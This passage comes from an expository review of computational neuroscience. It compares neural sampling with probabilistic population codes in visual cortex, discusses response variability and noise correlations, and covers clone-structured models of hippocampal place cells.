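The brain now has to infer the contrast as well as the strengths. Contrast still affects the neurons, even though g could account for it, because at low contrast the image gives little evidence about the strengths. The posterior therefore stays close to the prior, which is the same for every image. As contrast rises, the posterior moves towards values specific to the image. In the two-template example, if the system knew the contrast exactly, the first neuron's average activity would be cos 2s × c²/(c² + 0.25). That gives 0.50 at the peak and 0.35 at 22.5 degrees for c = 0.5, and 0.80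 and 0.57 for c = 1. The tuning curve again keeps its shape, but this time the response grows because the evidence improves.

In the full model, which also converts membrane voltages into firing rates, Orbán and colleagues found that the height of the tuning curves scaled with contrast while their width stayed roughly constant. They note that earlier attempts to reconcile sampling with this finding had failed. The model also reproduced surround suppression, in which stimulation outside a neuron's receptive field reduces its response.

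Haefner and colleagues concede that whenever a neural code makes a wrong prediction, its defenders can rescue it by blaming the choice of latent variables. Orbán and colleagues' result is less open to this objection than most, because they set most of the model's parameters from the statistics of natural images, without using neural data. The four remaining parameters all concerned how samples become voltages and firing rates. They took one from earlier literature, tuned the other three to recordings from V1, and kept the same settings for every comparison. Still, a good fit by one set of latent variables doesn't rule out others. Shivkumar and colleagues use the simpler linear model to show that a single system can fit several descriptions of its code, and they say they are not proposing it as a particularly good account of V1.

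### What V1 neurons respond to best

*Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex* reports that the preferred orientation of V1 neurons in mice often shifts when the stripes of a grating are wider or narrower than the width each neuron responds to most. If these neurons represented orientation, their preferred orientation ought to stay the same when the experimenter changes some other property of the image. A single lopsided Gabor template can explain the shift, because gratings with different stripe widths match it best at different angles.

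A neuron's preferred orientation can also depend on where the grating falls within its *receptive field*, the region of the visual field in which a stimulus affects the neuron. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues placed small patches of moving grating within the receptive fields of mouse neurons and found that the tuning was not uniform. An earlier abstract, *Heterogeneous orientation tuning across sub-regions of receptive fields of V1 neurons* (2022), reports variation of up to 90 degrees within a receptive field, the largest difference two orientations can have. For such a neuron, the preferred orientation measured with full-screen gratings may not hold in any one part of the receptive field. Fu and colleagues contrast these mouse cells with the Gabor-like receptive fields of primates, so the result is weaker evidence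 about monkeys or people.

Other researchers have dropped gratings and searched for the image that excites a neuron most. A direct search would require showing an animal too many images, so Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, searched with an artificial network. They recorded over 2,000 neurons in each of five mice during 5,000 natural images and trained the network to predict the responses. They then adjusted an image, step by step, until it drove a chosen model neuron as strongly as possible, and on later days they showed that image to the mouse while recording from the real neuron. The synthesised images contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. In one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to their own synthesised image than to the best Gabor patch, and the difference was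 statistically significant for 93 of them. Only two neurons responded significantly more strongly to the Gabor patch.

These results count against orientation as the latent variable, but other findings count against the template model too. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) synthesised 20 images for each neuron that differed from one another as much as possible. Their network predicted that each image would still excite the neuron at least 85% as much as its best image. For simulated cells with a single Gabor template, the 20 images were nearly the same. Many real mouse neurons instead had a receptive field with two parts, one that required a fixed pattern and one where almost any crop from a particular texture would do. When the mice saw the images, their neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as to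 their best image, a little below the prediction.

A neuron that tolerates shifts in a texture does more than measure the strength of one rigid pattern. Ding and colleagues suggest that such cells may help to find the boundaries of objects, where one texture meets another. The presence of a boundary would be a plausible and useful latent variable. But the synthesised images only show which observations drive the neuron, and other latent variables could produce the same preferences. Meffin and colleagues, using random noise and natural scenes, also found cells that one template wouldn't describe. The V1 neurons they recorded were each sensitive to between one and five spatial features.

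Recordings from macaque monkeys support one aspect of the template model, that strengths can go down as well as up. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) analysed 453 V1 neurons from two monkeys viewing natural images. Many of the neurons were active even when the screen was a uniform grey. One visual feature raised their activity above this baseline and another lowered it, and images in between changed it roughly in proportion to their similarity to the two features. The drops below baseline correspond to the negative values in the two-template example. The match is imperfect, because in a purely linear model the most suppressive image is the photographic negative of the most exciting one, whereas Karantzas and colleagues describe two distinct features. They also caution that differences in effective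 contrast could explain some of the suppression.

### What "orientation" is still good for

A physiologist could accept all this and go on describing V1 cells by their preferred orientation. The description is a single number that other laboratories can check, while a template or a synthesised image takes thousands of numbers. It is also fairly reliable. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, a study of how connections between neurons relate to what the neurons respond to, took preferred orientations from a computer model of the recorded cells. For 95% of the cells with reasonably clear tuning, the model's value was within 19.7 degrees of the measured one. Even Walker, Sinz and colleagues, who fitted a linear filter to each neuron, found that some of the filters looked much like ordinary Gabor patches. Preferred orientation is often enough for mapping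 a piece of cortex or comparing an animal's cells before and after training.

*Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* (2024) notes that simple artificial stimuli produce tuning curves in V1 neurons but are rarely the stimuli that excite those neurons most. A neuron's preferred orientation can therefore accurately summarize its responses to gratings without describing what the neuron represents.

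The same limit applies to other brain areas that need an estimate of orientation. In Shivkumar and colleagues' model, these areas can recover orientation from weighted sums of V1 activity. The right weight for each neuron depends on how well its template matches the images, so the weights differ between large gratings, small gratings, crossed gratings and rotated pictures of houses. An area that had learned to read orientation from one of these sets would have to learn new weights for another.

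## What response variability says about uncertainty

When an animal sees the same image many times, a neuron in its visual cortex fires a different number of spikes each time. Neuroscientists often call these differences noise, but Masquelier (2013), in *Neural variability, or lack thereof*, points out that what counts as noise depends on the function a researcher assumes the neuron has. If its function is to signal only orientation, then any variation that orientation doesn't explain is noise, including a reliable response to something the experimenter did not control, such as attention. Under the neural sampling code, the variability represents uncertainty, so activity varies more when the system is less certain. To test this, a researcher has to decide which variable the uncertainty is about, because a system can be nearly certain about its latent variable z and still be uncertain about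 the stimulus s.

### Probabilistic population codes

The main rival to sampling is the *probabilistic population code*, the hypothesis that weighted sums of activity give the logarithm of a posterior. Researchers usually write it for the stimulus parameter:

p(s|r) ∝ g(s) exp(h(s)·r)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must still be divided by a constant to make the probabilities add up to one. The product h(s)·r is short for h₁(s)r₁ + h₂(s)r₂ + …, where r₁, r₂, … are the neurons' spike counts or firing rates. Each hᵢ(s), called a *kernel*, is the amount that one spike from neuron i adds to the log probability of s. The factor g(s) contains everything that doesn't depend on the activity, including the prior.

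Neurons with independent Poisson spike counts, whose variance equals their mean, have this form, and for them hᵢ(s) is the logarithm of neuron i's tuning curve. Suppose neuron A fires an average of 20 spikes for a left tilt and 10 for a right tilt, neuron B does the reverse, and the two tilts are equally common. Each spike from A doubles the odds of a left tilt, and each spike from B halves them. If A fires 12 spikes and B fires 9, the odds are 2³, or 8 to 1, for left. If both fire twice as many spikes, the odds are 64 to 1. More activity therefore means more certainty, and a later brain area can combine two independent sources of evidence by adding up their spikes.

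Variability has no computational role in such a code. Physiologists measure it with the *Fano factor*, the variance of a spike count divided by its mean. The Fano factor is close to one for most neurons in sensory cortex, as it is for Poisson counts, and proponents of population codes often cite this as support. But Haefner and colleagues note that population codes can also work with Fano factors that change from stimulus to stimulus, and that sampling can produce values near one. If each spike marks a sample in which a template is present, and this happens with probability p, independent samples give a Fano factor of 1 − p, which is close to one when spikes are rare. Correlations between successive samples push it higher.

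### From samples to a population code

Shivkumar and colleagues showed that both hypotheses can be true of the same neurons. They start from the template model of V1, in which each neuron's activity samples the strength of one template. The experimenter knows nothing about templates and shows images that depend on s:

o = T(s) + noise with variance v

Here T(s) is the clean image for stimulus s. The system's own model assumes noise with variance w, which need not equal v. An observer records t samples from every neuron and wants to know p(s|r), where r is now each neuron's average over those samples. The derivation goes as follows:

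1. Work out how probable the samples are for a given image. By Bayes' rule, a single sample z has probability p(o|z)p(z)/p(o). For t independent samples, these probabilities multiply.
2. Collect the factors that contain the image. Each p(o|z) is a normal curve, and the product of t such curves is a single, narrower one. Its centre is the *reconstructed image*, Ar = r₁A₁ + r₂A₂ + …, which adds up the templates at their average strengths. This gives p(samples|o) = K × N(o; Ar, w/t) × p(o)^−t, where N is the normal curve with variance w/t and K does not depend on the image.
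3. Average over the images that the experimenter might have shown at s, which means integrating p(samples|o)p(o|s) over o. As t grows, the normal curve narrows to a spike, and Shivkumar and colleagues replace the integral by its value at the reconstructed image.
4. Apply Bayes' rule again, this time to s. The remaining terms are the prior over s and a normal curve for the difference between T(s) and Ar, with variance v. Multiplying out the squared difference leaves one term that depends on s alone and one that is linear in r.

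The result is exactly the formula for a probabilistic population code, with

g(s) = p(s) exp(−|T(s)|²/2v)

hᵢ(s) = T(s)·Aᵢ / v

The product T(s)·Aᵢ is the overlap between the stimulus image and template i, computed by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and summing. A neuron is informative about s only as far as this overlap changes with s. In the earlier example with two templates, at 0 and 45 degrees, the kernels are h₁(s) = c cos 2s / v and h₂(s) = c sin 2s / v, where c is the contrast. If all orientations are equally likely, g(s) is constant.

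### The factor that the third step ignores

The third step wrongly treats p(o)^−t as nearly constant across the width of the normal curve. The exponent grows with t, so this factor sharpens at the same rate as the curve and moves the peak of the integrand from the reconstructed image to the image for which the system's average inference would be r.

In the two-template example, the prior shrinks every inferred strength towards zero, so the mean activity is 0.8 times the input. A mean activity of 0.8 therefore corresponds to an input of 1, but the reconstructed image contains only 0.8 of the template. Because the matching input is always 1.25 times the mean activity, the formula stays linear, and the correct kernels are 1.25 times as large as the published ones.

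With other priors, a weighted sum of firing rates may only approximate the log posterior over orientation. In the binary version of the example, where each template is either present or absent, the matching input is a linear function of the log odds of a spike, log(r/(1 − r)). The log posterior is then a weighted sum of these log odds rather than of the firing rates. For continuous strengths, the published result becomes accurate when the system assumes very little noise, because the prior then hardly changes the estimates.

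### One set of neurons, several codes

Even with this correction, the main conclusion stands for the linear model with normal priors. The neurons sample the strengths of templates, and weighted sums of their average activity give the log probability of an orientation. Whether V1 uses sampling or a population code therefore depends on which variable we mean. In the binary version, each firing rate is also proportional to the probability that a template is present, which allows a third description.

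The population code for s depends partly on the experiment, because T(s) appears in the kernels. Weights learned from one set of images can therefore fail on another, even if only the contrast differs. Suppose a downstream area has learned the kernels for gratings at c = 1, with v = 0.05, and then receives the response to a grating at c = 0.5. Its best estimate of the orientation will still be right, but it will estimate its uncertainty as about 9 degrees when the correct value is about 13. Changes in overall brightness cause less trouble, because a model fitted to natural images usually has one template that represents brightness, and the others are insensitive to it.

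Orientation has no special status in the derivation either. If the experimenter shows only gratings at 0 degrees and varies their contrast, the same two neurons form a population code for contrast, with h₁(c) = 1.25c/v and h₂(c) = 0. Any other one-dimensional family of images would also work, as long as the templates overlap with it. Shivkumar and colleagues conclude that one can decode infinitely many such posteriors from the same neurons, and question whether orientation then gives an economical account of the neural code.

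The two posteriors can also have different shapes. If the brain had only the 0-degree template, gratings at 22.5 and −22.5 degrees would produce the same activity, so the posterior over orientation would have two peaks even though the posterior over the template's strength would have only one. Shivkumar and colleagues suggest that something similar might happen with images seen by both eyes, because V1 may have too few templates to reconstruct every possible input.

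### Uncertainty about orientation, uncertainty about templates

The two kinds of uncertainty can differ greatly in the two-template example. Changing the orientation by a small angle of δ radians moves the image by 2cδ, so with noise of variance v, an observer who has averaged many samples is still uncertain about the orientation by roughly √v/(2c) radians. The posterior variance of each template strength depends only on the system's prior and assumed noise. With precisions of 1 and 4, it is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for every image.

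| Contrast c | Image noise v | Uncertainty about orientation | Variance of samples within a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | about 13° | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.05 | about 6° | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.20 | about 13° | 0.2 |

Doubling the contrast halves the uncertainty about orientation, and then quadrupling the noise returns it to its original level. Neither change affects the spread of the samples. In general, the samples affect the uncertainty about s through their mean, and their spread matters only when the observer has too few samples to estimate that mean well. Orbán and colleagues treat membrane voltages about 20 milliseconds apart as independent samples. An observer would then have ten samples after 200 milliseconds, and the uncertainty in the second row of the table would be about 8 degrees instead of 6.

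Physiologists usually measure variability across trials. If the image noise is different on every trial, the system's posterior mean also varies across trials, with variance 0.64v. The total variance of activity is then 0.232 in the first two rows and 0.328 in the third. Adding noise to the image therefore increases variability across trials, while lowering the contrast does not, even though both changes affect an observer's uncertainty about orientation equally. Using the same noise pattern on every trial would remove this difference.

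Lange and Haefner (2022), in *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference*, distinguish two sources of response variability in neural codes in general. Responses can vary because the neurons encode a fixed posterior randomly, as in sampling, or because the posterior differs between trials. Only the first kind of variability is directly relevant to the sampling hypothesis, and standard recordings mix the two.

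### Ambiguous motion

Haefner and colleagues describe an unpublished analysis, relayed to them privately by the neuroscientist Eero Simoncelli, that seemed to refute sampling. If neural activity samples the posterior over velocity, responses should be more variable when the velocity of the stimulus is more ambiguous. The analysis covered many neurons in MT, a part of the visual cortex where neurons are strongly tuned to the direction of motion, and their responses were no more variable for the more ambiguous stimuli.

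The prediction depends on the assumption that z is velocity. MT neurons might instead represent the presence or absence of simple pieces of motion, much as V1 neurons might represent templates. When a long edge drifts behind a small round window, many velocities of the whole object are compatible with what is visible, because movement along the edge doesn't change the image. Yet there is little doubt that an edge is drifting across the window. A neuron that samples the presence of this piece of motion could respond with low variability even though the velocity is highly ambiguous.

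This reply shows that the analysis doesn't refute sampling in general, but it does so by leaving z unspecified. Haefner and colleagues say only that other latent variables "might make different predictions". Making the reply evidence for sampling would require fitting a model of moving images and working out which stimuli should make MT neurons more variable. The analysis is also hard to weigh without published methods or numbers, and for now it counts only against sampling of velocity.

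### Contrast, context and the spread of responses

The linear template model's samples have the same spread at every contrast, whereas the variability of real V1 neurons falls as contrast rises. The Gaussian scale mixture removes this mismatch by adding overall contrast as a latent variable. In the two-template example with known contrast c, the posterior variance of each strength is 1/(1 + 4c²), which falls from 1 for a blank screen to 0.5 at c = 0.5 and 0.2 at c = 1. The variance doesn't depend on the grating's orientation.

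Recordings largely support both parts of this prediction. In V1 neurons of anaesthetised cats, the membrane voltage varied less at high contrast, whether or not the grating had the neuron's preferred orientation, and changing the orientation had only a mild effect on this variability. Orbán and colleagues also analysed recordings from awake monkeys and found that the Fano factor fell as contrast increased, even after they matched the average spike counts, but stayed constant across orientations. They present this as evidence against population codes, which in their view tie the variance to the mean. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because population codes can accommodate changing Fano factors.

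The scale mixture also predicts how neurons behave without a stimulus. A blank screen provides no evidence about template strengths, so the posterior equals the prior and spontaneous activity consists of samples from the prior. In a model well adapted to natural images, the prior also equals the average posterior over those images. Spontaneous activity should therefore resemble the activity that natural scenes evoke, pooled over many scenes. In awake ferrets, spontaneous activity was closer to activity during natural movies than to activity during gratings or random patterns. An advantage of this comparison is that it requires no stimulus parameter.

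Changing the contrast does not clearly show which uncertainty the variability follows, because higher contrast makes both orientation and template strengths more certain. It also changes how strongly the image drives the neuron. Festa, Aschner and colleagues (2021), in *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*, changed the image around the receptive field instead. Their version of the scale mixture includes the system's uncertainty about the overall contrast, where Orbán and colleagues used a single best guess. Suppose an input of 10 is the contrast times a template's strength. If the contrast is between 1 and 2, the strength is between 5 and 10, but if the contrast is between 4 and 5, the strength is between 2 and 2.5, which is both lower and more certain. A larger image raises the estimate of the contrast, so it should make the neuron less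 variable even if the part inside the receptive field stays the same.

In anaesthetised macaques, enlarging natural images from 1 degree of visual angle to between 3.1 and 6.7 degrees lowered the average Fano factor of 261 neurons from 1.22 to 1.15. Of the 127 neurons with a significant change, 91% became less variable. In an awake monkey, the average spike count peaked when the image just filled the receptive field and declined for larger images, while the Fano factor kept falling. Festa and colleagues compared small and large images that evoked the same average count and found that the Fano factor was about 26% lower for the large ones, so firing rate can't explain the effect.

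These results support the view that neural activity represents an inferred quantity that depends on the whole scene, but the model fits the data only loosely. The surroundings had a much stronger effect in the model than in the monkeys. The simplest version of the model also predicted that response variance would fall with contrast, but it rises. Festa and colleagues fixed this by changing the assumed conversion from samples to spikes. The Fano factor, which is the variance divided by the mean, can fall even as the variance rises, because the mean rises faster. A model trained on white noise made qualitatively similar predictions, so the results support the multiplication of contrast and template strength more than any fine tuning to natural images.

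In *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* (2020), Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues offer a competing account. They attribute part of the variability to fluctuations in a neuron's *gain*, a factor that multiplies its firing rate, and propose that the size of these fluctuations encodes uncertainty about stimulus features. They manipulated uncertainty in several ways and found that gain variability in macaque V1 and V2, the next visual area, tracked uncertainty largely regardless of its source. This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where the spread of samples does not depend on noise in the image.

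But the table assumes that the system's estimate of the noise variance is fixed. If the system detected the extra 0.15 of noise in the third row and raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.40, the variance of its samples would rise from 0.2 to about 0.29. Variability would then follow uncertainty about orientation more closely, even though the neurons still sampled template strengths. Whether the two uncertainties change together in a given experiment therefore depends on both what z is and what the system has learned about noise.

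### Decoded uncertainty and the animal's choices

Showing that activity carries information about uncertainty over s is easier than showing that the brain uses that information. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to show that it does. In the most direct, a 2020 experiment, Edgar Walker and others recorded from V1 while monkeys sorted stimuli into categories, a task in which good decisions depended on how certain the monkey was. They used artificial networks to decode a whole likelihood function over the stimulus on each trial, without assuming Poisson spiking. The width of that function helped predict the monkeys' choices, even when the stimulus was held constant. In studies of people, uncertainty decoded from scans of the visual cortex correlated with how variable their reports of orientation were and with how uncertain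 they said they felt.

The image has to be held constant because changes in contrast, for example, could affect the activity and the choices separately. In the two-template example, decoded uncertainty can vary even for the same image. At c = 1 and v = 0.05, it is 6.4 degrees on an average trial, but the same kernels give 5.8 degrees when both neurons' mean activity happens to be 20% further from baseline. If an area read the activity this way, its uncertainty would be lower on such a trial, which might change the decision.

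The 2020 result is therefore good evidence that later processing uses V1 activity as a guide to how uncertain s is. It doesn't show that V1 uses a population code rather than sampling, because neurons that sample template strengths would allow the same decoding. Haefner and colleagues likewise think the result supports the representation of posteriors but doesn't favour any one code. The result also doesn't rule out a common cause inside the animal. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that fluctuating attention could alter both the activity and the choice.

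Their review also shows that studies assuming a population code usually relate decoded uncertainty to behaviour, while studies assuming sampling usually relate variability to the image and seldom test behaviour. The first group's results are mostly about uncertainty over s, and the second group's are mostly about uncertainty over z. Some of the apparent disagreement between them may come from this difference.

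### When neurons vary together

Two neurons' responses to repetitions of the same stimulus are often correlated. This *noise correlation* tends to be higher for neurons with similar tuning. Someone who thinks the neurons represent s will see it mainly as a defect. Say a slight clockwise turn of a grating makes neuron 1 fire more and neuron 2 fire less. If the two also fluctuate in this pattern while the grating stays still, nobody reading their activity can tell the fluctuation from a real turn. Such *differential correlations* limit how much information a population can carry about s, however many neurons it contains.

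On this view, an animal that attends to a task should reduce the correlations that limit information about the stimulus. Yet Lange and Haefner point out that experiments have found these correlations among the main patterns of shared variability in several tasks and brain areas. When animals switch between tasks, the correlations also seem to change to limit information about whichever stimulus parameter matters for the current task, although the evidence is mixed.

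Lange and Haefner explain this by assuming that the neurons encode a posterior over z and that this posterior depends on the animal's beliefs about the task. A monkey that has learned to judge whether gratings tilt clockwise has also learned which templates tend to be present on clockwise trials. If it begins to suspect a clockwise grating, those templates become more probable, and feedback from decision areas raises the activity of the matching neurons. Near the category boundary, a small change in this belief has almost the same effect on the posterior over z as a small change in s. Fluctuating beliefs therefore produce differential correlations, which should grow as the monkey learns the task and improves at it. A theory in which all such correlations come from noise in the incoming signal does not predict this growth.

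The derivation requires that the animal has fully learned the task and that the two categories are hard to tell apart. It holds for both sampling and population codes when there is little other noise, but with substantial noise it holds only for codes in which firing rates are linear in the posterior probabilities. This excludes standard population codes, which are linear in the logarithms of those probabilities. On this account, the correlations are also harmful, because an unfounded belief misleads any area that cannot correct for it.

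Noise correlations can also come from the shape of p(z|o) for a single image, without any change of belief. For example, suppose two templates of length one have an overlap of 0.5, with the same priors and assumed noise as in the earlier example. Both templates can account for some of the same pixels, so if one is stronger the other is probably weaker. The posterior correlation between their strengths is −0.4, and neurons that sampled them would have the same noise correlation. Neurons with similar tuning usually have positive noise correlations, so this simple model predicts the wrong sign. Uncertainty about overall contrast makes the correlation more positive, because a higher contrast would mean that both strengths are lower, so the samples rise and fall together.

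Farzmahdi, Kohn and Coen-Cagli (2025), in *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response covariability*, used this idea to predict that enlarging an image would lower the noise correlation between neurons whose features overlap and raise it between neurons whose features are distant. They compared two models of pairs of image features, one with a single contrast variable for both features and one with a separate variable for each. The shared variable described natural images better when the features overlapped, and separate variables were often better when the features were distant, presumably because distant features often belong to different objects. A larger image makes the contrast more certain in either case. For overlapping features, this removes a source of variability that the neurons share, so their correlation should fall. For distant features, it removes variability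 that each neuron had on its own, so any variability they still share should make up more of the total and the correlation should rise.

Recordings from V1 in four anaesthetised macaques showed both effects. When the images grew larger, the average correlation fell from 0.109 to 0.089 for pairs in which both receptive fields lay near the centre of the image. It rose from 0.047 to 0.052 for pairs in which one receptive field lay outside the smaller image. Each change had the same direction in all nine recording sessions and remained after matching for average spike counts. The changes were far smaller than in the model, where one example pair went from 0.96 to 0.78 and another from 0.08 to 0.28. Farzmahdi and colleagues note that a descriptive model, in which neurons divide their responses by a fluctuating signal that they may or may not share, could produce the same pattern.

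Haefner and colleagues raise a more general objection to using noise correlations as evidence for sampling. In practice, the posterior varies from trial to trial because of noise in the input and approximations in the inference, and this variation tends to have a similar shape to the posterior. If two template strengths are correlated in p(z|o), the system's estimates of them will also tend to vary together across trials. Any code that carries those estimates will then show roughly the correlations that sampling predicts, whether or not the neurons draw samples. Distinguishing the codes by their noise correlations would require quantitative predictions. The opposite effects that Farzmahdi and colleagues found therefore support their choice of latent variables (template strengths under a shared or separate contrast) more than the claim that V1 neurons sample them.

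## Place cells and the variable behind location

A *place cell* is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Here the stimulus parameter s is the animal's location. Animals have no sense organ for location, so they have to infer where they are from what they see, smell and touch and from how they have moved. They may infer much more than their position on the floor.

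### How experimenters plot a place field

To find a place cell, an experimenter lets a rat wander around a box, records spikes from its hippocampus and tracks its position with a camera. The experimenter then divides a floor plan of the box into small squares and calculates the neuron's average firing rate in each one. The resulting map is a tuning curve whose s is the rat's two-dimensional position, and the region where the rate is high is the neuron's *place field*. The map averages over everything else that varied while the rat was in a given square, such as which way it was facing, where it had come from and where it was about to go.

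In *Space is a latent sequence*, Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022) point out that an animal cannot derive a place field from the activity of its own neurons, because that requires a separate record of its true location. They call the idea that a neuron responds to a location "purely an interpretive convenience for the experimenter". A convenient description can also be true, so it matters how well location explains the neuron's firing.

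It has never explained all of it. Bingman (2025), in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, recalls that O'Keefe and Dostrovsky themselves noted other influences on their cells, but that more than 20 years of research then tried to attribute practically all the variation in firing to position. A code for location alone has trouble with several findings:

- Many place cells fire more when the animal faces or travels in a particular direction.
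- On the stem of a T-shaped maze, *splitter cells* fire differently depending on whether the animal is about to turn left or right.
- When a rodent has to run several laps of a track to earn one reward, some cells fire most on a particular lap.
- When the surroundings change, place cells may *remap*. Their fields can move, or stay where they are while the firing rates change.
- In two identical rooms, a cell can have the same field in both.

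Someone who thinks place cells represent location can add direction, lap number and other variables to the list of what they represent. *Three types of remapping with linear decoders* also describes an established spatial explanation for remapping, in which the hippocampus stores several maps and switches between them. This explanation fits cases where all the fields change together. But adding a variable or a map for each new finding doesn't predict the next one.

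### Several copies of one observation

Raju and colleagues propose a single explanation for all of these findings. They use a model from *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021). The model receives a sequence of observations and actions, and represents each observation, o, as coming from a hidden state, z. Each hidden state produces only one observation, but several hidden states, called *clones*, can produce the same observation. The likelihood p(o|z) is therefore fixed at 0 or 1, and the model only has to learn how likely each state is to follow another after a given action.

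Suppose an animal encounters three sequences equally often: A-D-E, B-D-E and C-D-F. A model that predicts each observation only from the previous one will assign probability 2/3 to E and 1/3 to F after D, whatever came before D. It cannot do better, because D looks the same in all three sequences.

With two clones of D, the model can predict perfectly. A and B lead to D₁, which leads to E, while C leads to D₂, which leads to F. A third clone is unnecessary because D has the same future after B as after A. The hidden state therefore records only as much of the past as is needed to predict what comes next.

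The model learns, without supervision, which clones to use. In one of Raju and colleagues' simulations, it started with 50 clones for every observation, then adjusted the transition probabilities over repeated passes through the data to make the sequence it had received as probable as possible. Many of the clones ended up unused.

Raju and colleagues define the activity of clone i at step n as its posterior probability given everything so far, where a stands for the actions:

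rᵢ(n) = p(zₙ = i | o₁, …, oₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The model computes each clone's activity by passing the probabilities from the previous step through the transitions for the latest action. It then sets every clone that doesn't belong to the current observation to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. If C came before D, D₂ has activity 1. If the model receives D without any history and uses only how often each clone occurs, D₁ has activity 2/3 and D₂ has 1/3.

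### Place fields without coordinates

Suppose D is a bare stretch of wall that looks the same in several places, and the animal reaches one of those places from C. The clone D₂ is active only in that place. An experimenter who plots D₂'s activity on a floor plan will see a place field, although the model never received a location.

In the simulations, an agent moved around a grid by stepping forward or turning left or right, observing a small patch at a time. From 50,000 steps in a room of 7 by 7 squares, the model learned a graph with the room's layout. The graph had four clones for each square, one for each direction the agent could face, so the model became sensitive to direction without being designed to.

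Sequences can also explain repeated fields. If A-D-E occurs in one room and B-D-E in another, and nothing that follows distinguishes them, the clone D₁ will be active in both rooms. In Raju and colleagues' simulation of two identical rooms joined by a corridor, the clones had the same fields in each room. They explain the large place fields in the middle of big, empty boxes in the same way. Far from the walls, neighbouring squares have similar histories, so one clone covers several squares.

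The model also explains what happens when an experimenter stretches a familiar space. For example, in a corridor with a red wall at the left end, a blue wall at the right end and three identical grey steps in between, the model would learn one clone for each grey step, labelled G₁, G₂ and G₃ from left to right. If the experimenter then lengthens the corridor to five grey steps, an agent walking right from the red wall activates G₁, G₂ and G₃ in turn, so G₂ is active on the second step from the left. An agent walking left from the blue wall activates G₃, G₂ and G₁, so G₂ is active on the fourth. After three grey steps the model predicts a wall, and when the agent meets more grey instead, activity spreads over several clones. Averaged over both directions, G₂ has a place field with two peaks, on the second and fourth steps.

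In 1996, John O'Keefe and Neil Burgess found that some place fields split in two when they lengthened a rat's box. The left peak was active when the rat travelled right. They explained the fields geometrically, by the rat's distances to the walls. Raju and colleagues note that a purely geometric model doesn't explain why each peak depends on the direction of travel.

The model reproduced over a dozen findings, including one that had puzzled its discoverers. Rats in a maze of four connected rooms changed their routes when experimenters locked some of the doors, but their place fields stayed the same. The experimenters concluded that place cells do not encode how the rooms connect. In the clone model, activity represents the animal's current state, while the connections between states encode the layout. Locking a door changes a few connections, which alters the best route but hardly affects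 the sequences that activate each clone.

Raju and colleagues also suggest that many hippocampal phenomena "might be artifacts of Euclidean place field mapping". This is persuasive for the stretched corridor, where G₂ always responds to two grey steps from an end wall, and the second peak appears because the experimenter plots a response to a history against position. It is less persuasive for splitter cells, which fire differently on the way to a left turn than on the way to a right turn, however anyone plots them. The plotting method explains only why this difference came as a surprise.

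The model also failed to reproduce the finding that rats' place fields stop repeating across two identical rooms when one room is turned by 180 degrees. The model's fields kept repeating until Raju and colleagues either retrained it with an asymmetric connection between the rooms or gave it a compass signal as an extra input. The rats probably had such a signal, an internal sense of direction that doesn't depend on the room's appearance. The model's successes are mostly qualitative matches to results that were already known. A stronger test would be to check its prediction that place fields are larger in a room with a checkerboard floor than in one with a random floor pattern, because the checkerboard repeats the same context.

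### Two corridors that differ in one cue

Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, recorded hippocampal activity while eleven mice learned to tell apart places that look the same. The mice ran on a ball through a virtual corridor 230 centimetres long. A pattern on the wall near the start indicated whether water would be available at a near or a far reward zone. The two versions of the corridor were otherwise identical, including both reward zones and the grey stretches between them. A mouse halfway along was therefore in the same location with the same view in both versions, and had to remember the pattern to know where to lick. Janelia's *Mapmaking in the mind* (2025), an account from the institute where the team worked, compares this to stepping out of a lift in a hotel where every floor looks alike.

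Sun and colleagues imaged an average of about 4,700 neurons per mouse in each session in CA1, one of the main regions of the hippocampus, and followed most of them for weeks. At each position, they compared the activity of the whole population in the two versions. Early in training, it was similar everywhere except at the pattern. Activity was also moderately similar across the grey stretches within a corridor, but this similarity faded by the third session. Activity in the two versions then diverged, usually first in the stretch before the far reward zone and later in the one before the near zone. By the end, activity at these places was nearly uncorrelated between the versions.

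Activity at the start and end of the corridor remained similar. This is expected if the neurons represent a hidden state, because the mouse cannot know which version of the corridor it is in before the pattern appears, and the version no longer matters after the reward.

Single cells also showed the change. Many began as ordinary place cells, active at the same position in both versions, and became splitter cells. Sun and colleagues found a continuum between the two types and suggest calling them all "state cells".

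The experiment also included occasional trials with longer grey stretches. In the near version, cells that normally fired just before the near reward kept firing throughout the extra distance, as if the mouse believed it was still in the same stretch. In the far version, activity jumped ahead to the pattern that normally preceded the far reward, then reset when the near reward zone came into view. Neither location nor distance travelled explains both results. The mouse's expectation of what would come next is a more natural explanation.

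One objection is that "near or far" could be another stimulus parameter, since the experimenter also knows which version of the corridor the mouse is in. That would describe the activity of a fully trained mouse reasonably well, but it would not explain why the activity took days to separate when the corridors differed from the first session, or why activity at the two ends never separated. A more serious objection is that some of the separation could reflect what the mice were doing. Trained mice licked, and probably slowed down, at different places in the two versions, and running speed affects hippocampal firing.

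### Which models learn in the same order

Sun and colleagues trained several models on the same sequences. Many learned to predict the next observation accurately without separating the two corridors as the mice did. These included standard recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, and transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Good prediction only requires activity to differ along the directions that feed into the prediction. The rest can stay the same, so activity in the two corridors can remain highly correlated overall even though the network distinguishes them.

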